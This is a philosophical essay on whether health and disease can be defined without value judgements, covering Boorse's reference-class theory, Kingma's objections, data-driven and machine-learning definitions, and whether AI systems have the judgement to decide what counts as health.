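Most people will say that heavy smokers are the wrong comparison group. But suppose the person is a woman of seventy-five, and women her age average 2.9 litres. Her score among them is +0.2, and a doctor who used it would tell her that her lungs were fine. Comparing her with other old women makes a low reading normal, just as comparing her with other smokers does. Naturalists have to explain why age justifies lowering the standard and smoking does not. They cannot answer that smokers' lungs are unhealthy, because health is what they are trying to define.

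Boorse could reply that smoke is part of the environment, so the harm it does counts as disease even if every smoker suffers it. This reply works for smoking, since researchers can measure what smoke does to lungs, but not for groups whose members have differed from other people since birth.

The result depends on the cutoff as well as the comparison group. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones, at a score of −2.5, and by that standard the person's lungs would be normal even among adults in general. A purely statistical cutoff also has odd results. If everyone's lungs grew by a litre overnight, 2.5% of adults would still fall below −1.96. Thorell describes Peter Schwartz's proposal to count more people as diseased where low function has worse consequences. Schwartz defined bad consequences biologically, as a reduced ability to do things that have long been standard for the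 species. But a healthy body sometimes has to suppress standard activities, so his definition may still need values.

### Which groups to allow

In *What is it to be healthy?*, Kingma (2007) argued that no one can choose the right reference classes without making value judgments. If doctors compared heavy drinkers only with one another, for example, many of their livers would count as healthy. Rejecting heavy drinkers as a reference class because their livers are diseased would be circular, since reference classes are supposed to explain the distinction between health and disease.

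Boorse describes a reference class as a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, and Kingma tests each part of this description. If "natural" means "occurring in nature", people with pneumonia qualify. If it means "common", then short-sighted people qualify, but queen bees do not because they are very rare. Uniformity does not exclude disease either, because people with a genetic syndrome often resemble one another so closely that doctors can easily recognise them. "Design" might mean whatever genes specify, which would include Huntington's disease, or whatever natural selection has maintained, which would include sickle-cell anaemia. Kingma does not rule out a better evolutionary answer, though she points out that Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to health.

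She then imagines a rival to Boorse's theory that differs only in also sorting people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function. Boorse accepts this result but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. On the rival theory, gay men are normal because they are compared with other gay men. The two theories do not differ on any fact about bodies, so no such fact can decide between them. Kingma concludes that choosing between them is a value judgement, which may reflect ideas about, for example, normal sexual attraction. She allows that once people have fixed the classes, a doctor can apply the theory without making further value judgements.

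Alex Broadbent finds this objection compelling, and asks in *Health as a Secondary Property* why the theory should not also sort people by post code, make of car or hair colour. Post codes are a more serious example than the others, because if doctors compared the residents of a polluted district only with their neighbours, lungs full of soot would seem healthy.

In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski (2012) looked for a value-free rule for choosing reference classes and proposed using their members' prospects of survival and reproduction. But very old people have poor prospects of both, and Boorse needs a reference class for them.

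### Letting a program choose

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in an essay called *The End of Theory* that scientists could stop proposing hypotheses and let algorithms find correlations, because "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." If he was right, a program might choose the reference classes and so answer Kingma's objection to Boorse.

An AI system could choose the features by a random draw from medical records, but this would not meet Kingma's objection to people's values deciding which features matter. One draw might select swollen lymph nodes and leave out blood pressure and age. Although a lottery has no values, people decided what went into the records, so their judgements limit what it can select. Kingma also asked for a fact that makes one class appropriate and another not, and a lottery doesn't supply one. The person with 3.0-litre lungs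 would be healthy if one draw selected smoking status, but might have a disease if the next draw left it out, and neither draw would be evidence for either conclusion.

Using every feature at once would avoid the lottery, but it would put each person in a class of one. Everyone would then be exactly average for their class, and nobody would ever count as ill. Developers of "digital twins", which are computer models of individual patients, try to collect as much data as possible, partly so that they need not assume in advance what is relevant. But a program still has to ignore most differences between people, and it needs some basis for deciding which ones to ignore.

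An AI system might learn to identify healthy people through supervised learning, in which people give a program examples with the answers attached and the program adjusts itself until its own answers match. It would need records that somebody had labelled "healthy", just as a program that learns to identify flamingos needs photographs labelled "flamingo". Whoever labels the records must therefore already have a concept of health. A program trained on records that psychiatrists labelled in 1960, when they classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, would have learned to label gay men as ill.

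People who train AI systems can overlook the human judgements in their data. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program to tell criminals from other people by their faces and reported nearly 90% accuracy. They praised it for having no "subjective baggage". But its examples of criminals were people with convictions, so the labels reflected the judgements of the police who arrested them and the courts that convicted them.

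Labelling people by what happened to them avoids circular labels. A program could learn to predict who will die within ten years without any doctor having to say who was healthy. But somebody would still have to decide that survival will stand in for health, much as the manufacturer of the hospital risk score decided that cost would stand in for need. Survival is a poor substitute in some ways. Athlete's foot and colour blindness are diseases that kill hardly anyone, while poverty shortens lives and is not a disease. Boorse's theory avoids these mistakes by basing health on what each part of the body does. But it also needs a goal, and he admits that biologists' interests help to select it.

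Unsupervised learning uses no labels, but its results still depend on human choices. The program looks for clusters, which are groups of records that resemble one another, as businesses do when they sort their customers into types. A defender of Anderson could argue that this avoids circularity, and that the clusters are free of theory and values because they come from the data alone. But someone has to choose what to measure and how much a difference of ten centimetres in height counts against a difference of ten years in age. Other weights would produce other clusters. The records also cover some people better than others. Programs that detect skin cancer have been less accurate on dark skin, probably because their training images included too little of it.

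Even perfect records would not remove the main difficulty. Suppose the program finds tight clusters of men, women, infants, heavy smokers and people with Down's syndrome. Its output doesn't show which of these groups have their own standard of health and which have a health problem. Somebody has to decide that, and needs some idea of health to do so, which was the starting point of Kingma's objection.

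These arguments refute Anderson's view, at least about health. They weaken naturalism less, because a theory need not involve values. Building a thermometer requires some theory of heat, for example, but temperature does not depend on values. If biology supplied a theory of which groups to compare, a naturalist could give it to the program. The case against deriving health from data therefore depends on Kingma's claim that biology supplies no such theory. Machine learning does little to support or undermine that claim.

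The Swiss Science Council, which advises the Swiss government, reached a similar conclusion in *Les notions de santé et de maladie à l'ère du numérique* (2019), a report that includes an analysis by the philosopher Dominic Murphy. The council expected data to be very useful to medicine but held that concepts of health and disease cannot rest on empirical findings alone, because context and social expectations strongly influence them.

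### Defining genetic diseases from data

Geneticists have practical reasons to want better definitions. In *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Genetics* (Solomon, Cheatham and colleagues, 2025), Melissa Haendel and Yousif Shwetar explain that catalogues of disease overlap only partly and often conflict. Two catalogues use the name "Hoffman syndrome" for entirely different conditions, so a program that matched diseases by name would merge them. One condition involves enlarged muscles and an underactive thyroid, and the other involves a weak immune system and malformed limbs.

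Haendel and Shwetar propose combining software that reasons over formal definitions with language models that extract facts from databases and the medical literature. The system would suggest where to merge two diseases or split one, and people would help reach a consensus. Chatbots would collect details that doctors rarely see, such as a baby who cries without tears. If a patient mentioned patchy skin, the chatbot might ask about cancer and diabetes, because both are associated with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder. The researchers warn that the chatbots must not lead patients towards particular answers.

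This differs greatly from Anderson's idea, because the system would start from definitions that experts have already written, and choosing the chatbot's questions would require existing medical knowledge. The system would also address Haendel and Shwetar's question of where one disease ends and another begins, not Kingma's question of what makes any of them diseases. Boorse saw that these questions are separate, since being free of all disease is the same however doctors divide diseases up. Programs could therefore revise much of the catalogue of genetic diseases without anyone having to agree on what health is.

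Some cases raise both questions. If the new data showed that many people with a supposedly harmful gene variant never develop symptoms, researchers could measure how many. But somebody would still have to decide whether those people had a mild form of the disease or were healthy people with an unusual variant.

### How naturalists reply

Boorse has answered that Kingma's rival theories are inventions. He aims to describe the concept that doctors already have, and he says that alternative concepts "exist only in the minds of philosophers" (quoted in Binney, 2022, *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*). If doctors never use other reference classes, their practice shows which ones are right.

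Binney shows that doctors do use other comparison groups. A WHO-sponsored conference in 1992 agreed to diagnose osteoporosis in anyone whose bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Doctors therefore compare both old women and old men with young women. On this definition, about 22 million women and 5.5 million men in the European Union had osteoporosis in 2010. Members of the public in a focus group thought it strange that "normal" made no allowance for age.

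Doctors chose this comparison because they wanted to predict broken bones. Bone density falls with age, so a woman of eighty can be normal for her age and still be likely to break a hip. Comparing her with other women of eighty would hide that danger, and Binney cites figures in which 28.7% of people who break a hip die within a year. Boorse considers osteoporosis and suggests that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone. He admits that this would make menopause a disease. It would also not explain why doctors compare old men with young women. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds that doctors who diagnose low bone density in children also adjust their reference classes based on what they already know about health and disease.

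Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, thinks naturalists have better replies than Boorse's. He points out that a person can understand "statistically normal function within a reference class" without already knowing what "healthy" means, so the definition is not circular. Only its justification relies on earlier beliefs about who is healthy, and philosophers justify most theories that way, for example by testing a theory of causation on clear cases of cause and effect. Werkhoven also denies that those earlier beliefs have to be value judgements. People have sometimes welcomed a disease and despised a healthy trait, which suggests they recognise disease by something other than their dislike of it.

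Werkhoven also offers a rule for excluding reference classes. If it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, doctors have to compare people who have it with people who do not, so the condition cannot define a reference class. This rule excludes short sight and Down's syndrome. It allows sex and species, he argues, because it makes no sense to ask whether being a woman or a parrot is a disease.

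Age fits the rule less well. Werkhoven says that people do not usually ask whether being in one's early forties is a disease, but Binney cites researchers who argue that ageing is one. If their question makes sense, the rule excludes age groups, and Boorse's theory loses a reference class it needs. The rule also depends on which questions people find sensible. Werkhoven uses it to exclude sexual orientation, assuming that one can sensibly ask whether homosexuality is a disease. Someone who finds that question as absurd as asking whether being a woman is a disease could use the same rule to include sexual orientation, so values would still affect the choice of reference class.

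Thorell defends a weaker form of naturalism, which she calls subjectively salient naturalism. On this view, facts about how well a heart pumps exist whether or not anyone cares about them, but people's interests determine which of these facts they call "health". She compares this with body mass index. A person's weight divided by the square of her height is a fact about her, and doctors calculate it because they find it useful. Similarly, someone who inherits 20,000 books can shelve them by author or by size, and neither arrangement is the true one.

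Scientific standards limit the choice of definition. Dividing a person's IQ by the length of her nose produces a real number, but that number would be of little use for predicting anything about her body. Thorell allows that several definitions may meet these standards, and separates health for survival from health for reproduction. Homosexuality might then lower a person's reproductive health without affecting their health for survival. M. Cristina Amoretti and Elisabetta Lalumera defend a similar position in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (2021). They observe that values influence how people apply even scientific terms such as "water" and "confidence interval".

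This moderate naturalism is easier to defend than Boorse's version. It accepts Kingma's point that people choose the reference classes, but it still allows a whole society to be wrong about a disease, because individual cases depend on the facts once people have fixed the classes. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a theory based partly on values should be called naturalist.

### What naturalism would mean for AI

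If Boorse is right that biology determines the reference classes, then whether a state is a disease is an empirical question. An AI system's lack of ethical judgement would matter no more than it does when the system predicts a protein's shape. A system that assessed bodily function better than doctors do would have theoretical authority over which states are diseases. It would still not have final authority, because scientists treat every empirical answer as open to correction.

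Its answers would also leave practical decisions open. Boorse separates identifying a disease from deciding whether to treat it, so an insurer would still have to decide which diseases to pay for, and a transplant network which patients to put first. The more a naturalist removes values from the definition, the less it helps answer the practical questions that make people care who defines health.

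If moderate naturalism is right, people have to choose the goal, the reference classes and the cutoff, but a program can do the rest and help them choose. For osteoporosis, it could estimate how many future fractures doctors would miss if they compared old women with one another, and how many more women would be diagnosed but never break a bone if doctors compared them with young women instead. It could not work out from those numbers how many unnecessary diagnoses are worth accepting to prevent one broken hip.

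### Models that learn from what people write

Large language models first learn by predicting the next word in enormous collections of writing. Developers then refine them with examples of good answers and with people's ratings of the models' own answers. The models therefore learn both without labels and with them, so the objections to both methods might seem to apply.

The objections do refute one claim a developer might make, that a model's definition of health is value-free. The model learns the word "healthy" from people who use it to express approval, and the people who rate its answers prefer some uses of the word to others. A model's agreement with Boorse also would not be independent evidence for his theory, since the model has learned from the medical tradition he set out to describe.

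This does not rule out a model having authority over the concept. Medical students also learn what "healthy" means from teachers and books influenced by values. If learning a concept from other people's judgements disqualified someone from defining it, nobody could define it. Werkhoven's point about justification applies here too. A model could start from judgements that most people share, look for a definition that fits them, and then use the definition to question some of those judgements, as philosophers do. Unlike clusters of blood-test results, a language model's definition can come with reasons that people can assess.

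A model might do part of Boorse's work better than he could. Boorse tested his theory mainly against medical textbooks and one large catalogue of diseases. A model could test both his theory and Kingma's rival to it against millions of documents, and would probably find the exception for osteoporosis quickly. But an accurate report of how doctors use a word does not settle how they ought to use it, just as counting supporters does not settle the championship in Gallie's imaginary sport. A model's report would also depend on whose writing its developer had collected, and doctors write far more of the medical literature than patients do.

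## The argument that defining health takes judgement

Medical records do not determine the goals, reference classes and cutoffs in a definition of health, so someone has to choose them. A language model could make these choices and give reasons for them. The main argument against giving it the final say has four premises:

1. Defining health takes judgement.
2. Judgement takes deliberation, ethical commitment and responsible action.
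3. No current AI system has all of these.
4. Whatever lacks them should not have the final say on questions that take judgement.

If the premises are true, no current AI system should have the final say over what health means. Doctors could still use AI to draft definitions or estimate their effects, and the conclusion might not hold for future systems. The last premise covers only questions that take judgement, because people don't object to a calculator having the final say on long division.

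### Reckoning and judgement

The second premise comes from Brian Cantwell Smith, whose book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2019. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, Smith used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation computers excel at. He applied the term to both early AI programs, which followed rules people had written, and later ones, which learn from data. The University of Toronto, where he was a professor, summarises his definition of judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A good magistrate is dispassionate because she favours neither side, but she is also committed because she cares whether the defendant did it.

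Smith does not think more computing power would turn reckoning into judgement. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thinks the obstacle is how algorithms engage with the world. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024), a paper about ChatGPT, explains that he wants a system to be "existentially committed", meaning directed at real things and caring about the distinctions it draws.

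Suppose a laboratory swaps two blood samples, and a healthy young cyclist's report shows a cell count far above the threshold for leukaemia. A program designed to compare the count with the threshold has worked correctly if it flags the result. A doctor who cares whether the cyclist has leukaemia will wonder whether the blood is the cyclist's. But a programmer could add a check for unlikely results, so a single good output doesn't show which kind of thinking produced it. Smith could reply that the check reflects the programmer's concern for patients, not any concern on the program's part.

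In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston describes a related ability, discretion, which is the ability to adjust a general rule to a particular case. It takes both intellectual and moral understanding. A doctor treating someone like Peter Allen needs intellectual understanding to see that he differs from most people with leukaemia, and moral understanding to see how much the word "leukaemia" could damage his life. But discretion needs a rule to adjust, so it fits applying a definition better than choosing one, where people first have to decide what the rule is for.

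Much of the work of defining diseases looks more mechanical than this. The task force on kidney equations worked through six criteria, and doctors diagnose osteoporosis at a fixed number of standard deviations. If committees follow rules, a program could follow them too. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, even showed how an algorithm could advise on moral dilemmas using the principles of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which include respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm.

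These principles are "prima facie", meaning each holds unless another outweighs it. Someone therefore has to supply the weights, or past cases from which a program can learn them. The kidney task force had the same problem. Its criteria included agreement with measured filtration and the consequences for care, but listing both does not determine how much of one to give up for the other. The objection does show that not every use of a definition requires judgement. The first premise is plausible if it means that somebody has to exercise judgement at some stage, which leaves open whether an AI system could do so.

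### Preferences, predictions and ends

In *Moral AI*, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer propose that developers survey the public's moral views to work out how much weight people give each consideration. The developers would then correct for biases caused by ignorance, combine the answers into a group judgement and build a model of it. Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026), in *Computer programs for moral advice*, call this approach highly plausible but draw three distinctions to improve it.

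Lindblom and Gustavsson distinguish reasons from preferences, and think developers should train models on reasons. Two people might both want doctors to call obesity a disease, one because insurers would then pay for treatment and the other because he finds fat people disgusting. A survey of preferences would count their answers equally. They also distinguish deliberation from ranking. A ranking records what someone thought on the day of the survey, but a person who ranked early warning of leukaemia above peace of mind might reverse the order after hearing Allen's story.

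Finally, they distinguish judgement from prediction, and warn that people who confuse the two will misread a model's advice. Suppose a model correctly predicts that most well-informed people would call obesity a disease. A doctor can accept this prediction and still think those people would be wrong, but she cannot accept the judgement that obesity is a disease and deny that it is one. Lindblom and Gustavsson offer these distinctions as a guide to building better moral AI and do not call for a ban. Their work supports the first two premises, but they hope to make the third less true.

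Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) are more pessimistic in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*. Medicine often requires people to think about what to aim for, as well as how to achieve it. A patient may have to decide how much she values the chance to have children later, or a son whether to turn off his father's ventilator. Sparrow and Hatherley predicted that machines would not be able to reason about such questions for the foreseeable future. Language models now discuss them at length, so the prediction looks doubtful if reasoning means setting out relevant considerations and drawing a conclusion from them.

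Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, they also claim that people should take moral advice seriously only if whoever gives it can stand behind it, and that machines cannot do this. This claim depends less on what models can write. A friend who advises a man to turn off the ventilator will have to face him at the funeral. If he later learned that she had never cared either way, he would have reason to reconsider her advice, even if everything she said had been true.

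A reader who is convinced by a moral argument in a book can adopt it and defend it herself, even if the author is long dead. She could do the same with an argument from a language model. But if the model had final authority over what health means, its definition would bind her whether or not she or anyone else was willing to defend it.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to think that no amount of information would settle some of these questions. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls a choice hard when each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The choice between two thresholds for leukaemia could be like this. The lower one warns more people, and the higher one spares more people distress. Suppose a committee knew exactly how many patients each threshold would affect, and how badly, and still found neither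 better. It might conclude that the two were equally good. Chang's "small improvement argument" tests that conclusion:

1. Neither threshold is better than the other overall.
2. The lower threshold with a clearer leaflet for patients is better than the lower threshold alone.
3. The lower threshold with the leaflet is still not better than the higher threshold.
4. If the two thresholds were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The lower threshold with the leaflet is better than the lower threshold alone but not better than the higher one, so the two are not equally good.

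Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value but differ greatly in kind. She denies that the difficulty of comparing them comes from ignorance, because a person can face it even when judging which of two desserts tastes better to her right now. She also denies that it comes from the lack of a common unit, because no unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly adds more to a life.

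Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one of them. Someone choosing between law and philosophy can put her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives her a new reason to choose it. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, explains that she can also drift into a career without committing to it. It summarises a talk in which Chang said that machines can never make such commitments.

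Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, uses Chang's theory to argue against delegating hard choices to AI. In ordinary decisions people look for the right answer, but in hard choices they are more like authors. One of his examples is whether a society short of health resources should prioritise its worst-off members or the people who would gain most from treatment. He says it would be easy to write an algorithm that picked one group, but people who followed it would give up the power to shape who they are. If he is right, a more accurate system would not help, because the question has no right answer.

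Many questions about health are not hard in this sense. Whether a slave's wish to escape was a disease is an easy question, and an AI system could get it right. Some philosophers also deny that options are ever on a par, and think that hard choices involve only ignorance or vagueness. A better-informed system might resolve the ignorance, and even Chang allows people to settle vague cases arbitrarily. "Leukaemia" is vague enough that nobody should agonise over whether the cut-off is 9.9 billion cells or 10 billion. But choosing arbitrarily between 5 billion and 10 billion would be careless, given what the diagnosis did to Allen.

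Chang's theory is also about individuals. In her account, a commitment needs no recognition from anyone else, and the person who made it can undo it a moment later. Laboratories and insurers could not rely on a definition that rested on such a commitment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adapts her ideas to groups of people with different stakes in a system, and redefines a commitment as a developer's pledge to those people about how the system should operate. In Chang's terms this is closer to a promise, because it depends on someone else accepting it. An organisation can make promises through its rules, even if it has no will of its own. Chang's reason for thinking that machines cannot commit therefore does not show that they could not take part in collective commitments. Kozlovski's worry about authorship still applies to the public, but it applies equally to a human committee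 that meets in secret.

### Whether a machine could notice a hard choice

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people, and proposes designing them to recognise hard choices so that people can step in. She told Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that this would be expensive but is necessary for aligning AI with human values. Forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and machines could repeat the distortion on a huge scale.

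Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that most AI agents could not recognise a hard choice, because their developers build them to optimise. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the scores. Two totals are either equal or one is higher, so the method cannot represent parity. Another method, Pareto optimisation, lists every option unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. This does not separate hard choices from easy ones, since the list could include, in Wang's example, both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

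Pareto optimisation is useful for ruling options out. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers further gives very sick patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organs. The researchers could discard any policy that was worse than another in some respect and better in none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

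Wang suggests that a program could detect hard choices by using several sets of weights and checking whether the same option always scores highest. Suppose the lower threshold for leukaemia scores 8 for early warning and 4 for peace of mind, while the higher one scores 5 and 7. With a weight of 0.6 on warning and 0.4 on peace of mind, the lower threshold wins by 6.4 to 5.8. With the weights reversed, it loses by 5.6 to 6.2, so the program would report a hard choice. If a better leaflet raised the lower threshold's score for peace of mind to 4.5, that threshold's totals would rise to 6.6 and 5.9. It would still win with the first set of weights and lose with the second, as Chang's argument requires.

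The result depends on which weights the program is allowed to use. If it used only weights between 0.55 and 0.65 for early warning, the lower threshold would win every time and the choice would look easy. Someone has to decide which weights are reasonable, and much of the disagreement about the threshold is about that decision.

Wang argues that even a program that detected a hard choice could not resolve it. Resolving one means coming to prefer an option through deliberation, which can require people to reconsider their own aims. Wang knows of no technology that lets AI agents change their objectives as freely as people do, and he doubts that building one would be wise, because an agent that could revise its aims might adopt harmful ones. He concedes that nobody expected older software to detect hard choices. Laboratories used the kidney equation for years even though it never detected any.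 But he argues that the problem matters more for AI, because AI systems are often more general and people supervise them less closely.

He thinks language models play the part of someone making a choice but don't make one, because the objectives are not their own. A model might learn to predict which choices people find hard, but he doubts that developers could collect the data for this, because few people can reliably tell parity from uncertainty or indifference.

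### Commitment and the right answer

A doctor could be excellent at diagnosis and care nothing for her patients. They would have good reason to resent her, but her diagnoses would still be right. Perhaps the ethical commitment that the second premise requires matters for praise and blame but not for getting the answer right. If so, an indifferent AI system could define health as well as a devoted committee could, provided there is a right answer and the system can find it.

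One reply is that there is often no correct answer. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* considers a tool that learns from the past decisions of ethics committees. It warns that doctors and patients may defer to the tool, although complex moral decisions usually have no objectively correct answer. But this reply also undermines the committees, because if nobody can know the answer, their years of experience give them no more expertise than the tool.

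In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas stresses the value of procedures as well as outcomes, which suggests a better reply. A patient may reasonably want people who considered her interests to draw the line between sick and healthy, even if an indifferent system would have drawn it in the same place. On this view, commitment matters because of how people ought to treat one another. This is a good reason to involve people who care, but it does not show that their definition would be more accurate.

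### What current systems lack

Smith's book appeared before ChatGPT, so the third premise needs newer support. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people's judgements express what they care about, and that they can lose relationships or jobs over mistakes. A language model instead calculates which words are likely to come next, and it produces any defence of its answer the same way.

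This description is accurate but incomplete, and it does not show that a model cannot deliberate. One could also describe a doctor's diagnosis as a series of movements of her tongue and lips. Deliberation depends on whether the process that selects the words responds to the right considerations. Researchers can test this to some extent. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found, for example, that models' answers to moral dilemmas varied with the context and were not uniformly utilitarian.

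*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) uses three conditions from the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino: a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. It concludes that AI systems meet none of them. Tests can show how well a model applies moral norms, though some philosophers will say this is not the same as understanding them. No agreed test shows whether a model is conscious. Whether it can assume responsibility depends partly on whether anyone can hold it responsible, which researchers cannot discover by studying the model alone.

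According to *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, AI also lacks the embodied, practical relationship to the world that people share, in which they have to live with the consequences of their decisions. An AI system that defined leukaemia, for example, could never be diagnosed with it. But men help to define disorders of pregnancy, and they can learn what matters by listening to women who have had them. Lack of first-hand experience is a reason to consult patients, and it would disqualify AI systems only if they could not learn enough from what patients told them.

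The third premise is therefore weakest on deliberation, where new models can quickly overtake old evidence. It is more secure on responsibility.

### Rules that bind without judging

A written constitution seems to be a counterexample to the fourth premise. It neither deliberates nor cares about anything, but in many countries it overrides parliaments and presidents. If a document can have that much authority without judgement, perhaps an AI system can too.

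But people write a constitution, judges decide what it requires in each case, and legislators or voters can amend it. A definition of health written by an AI system could work in the same way if a legislature adopted it and courts interpreted it. The legislature and the courts, not the system, would then have the final say.

Anthropic, an AI company, trains its models to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri thinks the list helps the public see and debate the values behind a model, although it does little to explain particular decisions. But he argues that principles drafted by a private company lack the political community that makes a real constitution legitimate. He proposes that citizens help write the principles and that special courts handle disputes about them. Even in this more democratic version, people would have to exercise judgement, both in writing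 the principles and in handling the disputes.

### The capacities that judgement requires

Smith's definition of judgement is too general to test, but it implies more specific capacities that a committee or an AI system would need. To deliberate about a threshold for leukaemia, the committee or system must recognise the considerations that matter, such as a patient's chances of survival and of getting insurance, weigh them against each other, and notice when information is missing. For example, if every study of anxiety had looked only at patients in treatment, it should seek information about people like Allen, who never needed treatment.

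Ethical commitment requires steadiness. Someone committed to sparing patients needless fear should not change her mind because a colleague rewords the question or keeps insisting that she is wrong. But she should change it for a good reason, such as a trial showing that early treatment saves lives. If she still refused to lower the threshold for diagnosis, she would be putting the threshold ahead of her patients.

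To act responsibly, a person who defines health must justify the definition to the people it affects, with reasons they can assess. She must also answer for the result, which includes accepting criticism and putting things right if the definition does harm.

### Answering for the result

Answering for a result takes both ability and social standing, as the correction of the kidney equation shows. Somebody had to understand what the race term had done, find the patients whose waiting time it had reduced and work out how much each had lost. An AI system could do much of this, perhaps faster than the transplant programmes did. But patients also needed an organisation that they could demand a correction from and that had the power to change their place in the queue. The national transplant network had that power because of its position, and a more capable organisation without that position could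 not have changed anyone's waiting time.

A hospital clerk may know exactly what went wrong but have no power to correct it. Patients can sue a company even though it has no feelings, because the law treats companies as able to owe money and be at fault. Legislators could give an AI system similar legal standing, and even let it hold funds to pay compensation.

The system would probably not be answering for anything then. Fines influence companies because the people who own and run them want to keep the money. Sparrow and Hatherley observe that guilt, shame and punishment, central to how people think about responsibility, hardly apply to machines. If the manufacturer had to refill the system's compensation fund, the manufacturer would be the one answering. Legal standing would mean more if the system had something of its own to lose and cared about losing it, but that depends on whether AI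 systems can care about anything.

Sparrow and Hatherley would leave responsibility with people, as with drugs. Nobody can be sure how a patient will respond to a cancer drug, but people can still ask whether the doctor was right to prescribe it. Likewise, designers can be responsible for how an AI system performs, hospitals and doctors for using it, and the treating doctor for acting on its output.

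This arrangement works for advice and for delegated decisions, but it conflicts with final authority. If a hospital can overrule an AI system's definition of health, the system does not have the final say. If the hospital cannot, it has to answer for harm it has no power to stop. It could still answer for having handed over the decision, as a doctor answers for an injection she cannot reverse, and it could apologise and pay compensation. But it could not change the definition for the next patient. The conflict would remain even if the system deliberated better than any committee.

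Groups of people do not always take responsibility for their definitions either. The people at the 1992 conference agreed on a threshold for osteoporosis and then dispersed. A woman who takes unnecessary drugs today because of that threshold may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility for it. She needs an institution that still exists, will listen to her complaint and has the power to change the threshold.

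## How well AI systems recognise and weigh moral considerations

Whoever sets the threshold for diagnosing leukaemia has to notice that a diagnosis can make someone like Peter Allen lose his life insurance, and then weigh that against the value of an early warning of cancer. Researchers have tested whether language models can notice and weigh moral considerations, though they used dilemmas from daily life, work and medicine rather than definitions of disease. Their results are relevant to the premise that no current AI system has everything judgement requires, and especially to whether models can deliberate.

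### Good answers and good reasons

Moral performance means producing morally acceptable answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. A medical student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam performs well, but she may not know what to do when a patient has a problem that was not on the exam. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would not be good at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as those that come from believing that division always makes a number smaller.

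Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out the distinction in *Nature* in 2026. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, since nobody can test it on every case in advance. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants.

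*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises three obstacles to measuring moral competence that Haas and colleagues describe. One is imitation, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model trained on a great deal of moral reasoning may reproduce the surface of that reasoning without any stable commitments underneath.

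Moral problems also involve many considerations, and one that matters in one case may be irrelevant in another. A patient's age may affect whether a hip operation is worthwhile but not whether she should be told the truth about her diagnosis. Finally, one model serves people with very different moral outlooks and can answer from the standpoint of several of them, so testers cannot compare its answers with a single agreed standard.

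Most tests do little to measure how well AI systems recognise and weigh moral considerations. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of the field by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, finds that the tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match people's verdicts on carefully prepared cases.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered case

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, deciding how important each is, explaining why it matters, combining these reasons into a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. They gave twelve published cases to members of the public and to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each ability.

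The published cases made the relevant features easy to spot because they left out most other details and used words such as "steal" and "lie". No model did significantly worse than the public on any ability. Four of the six models did better at identifying features, and three did better at weighting them.

For a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases in more neutral language, hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and added professional philosophers to the comparison. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing those features. All the models still matched the public at explaining reasons and reaching conclusions. The philosophers did no better than the public at any of these tasks.

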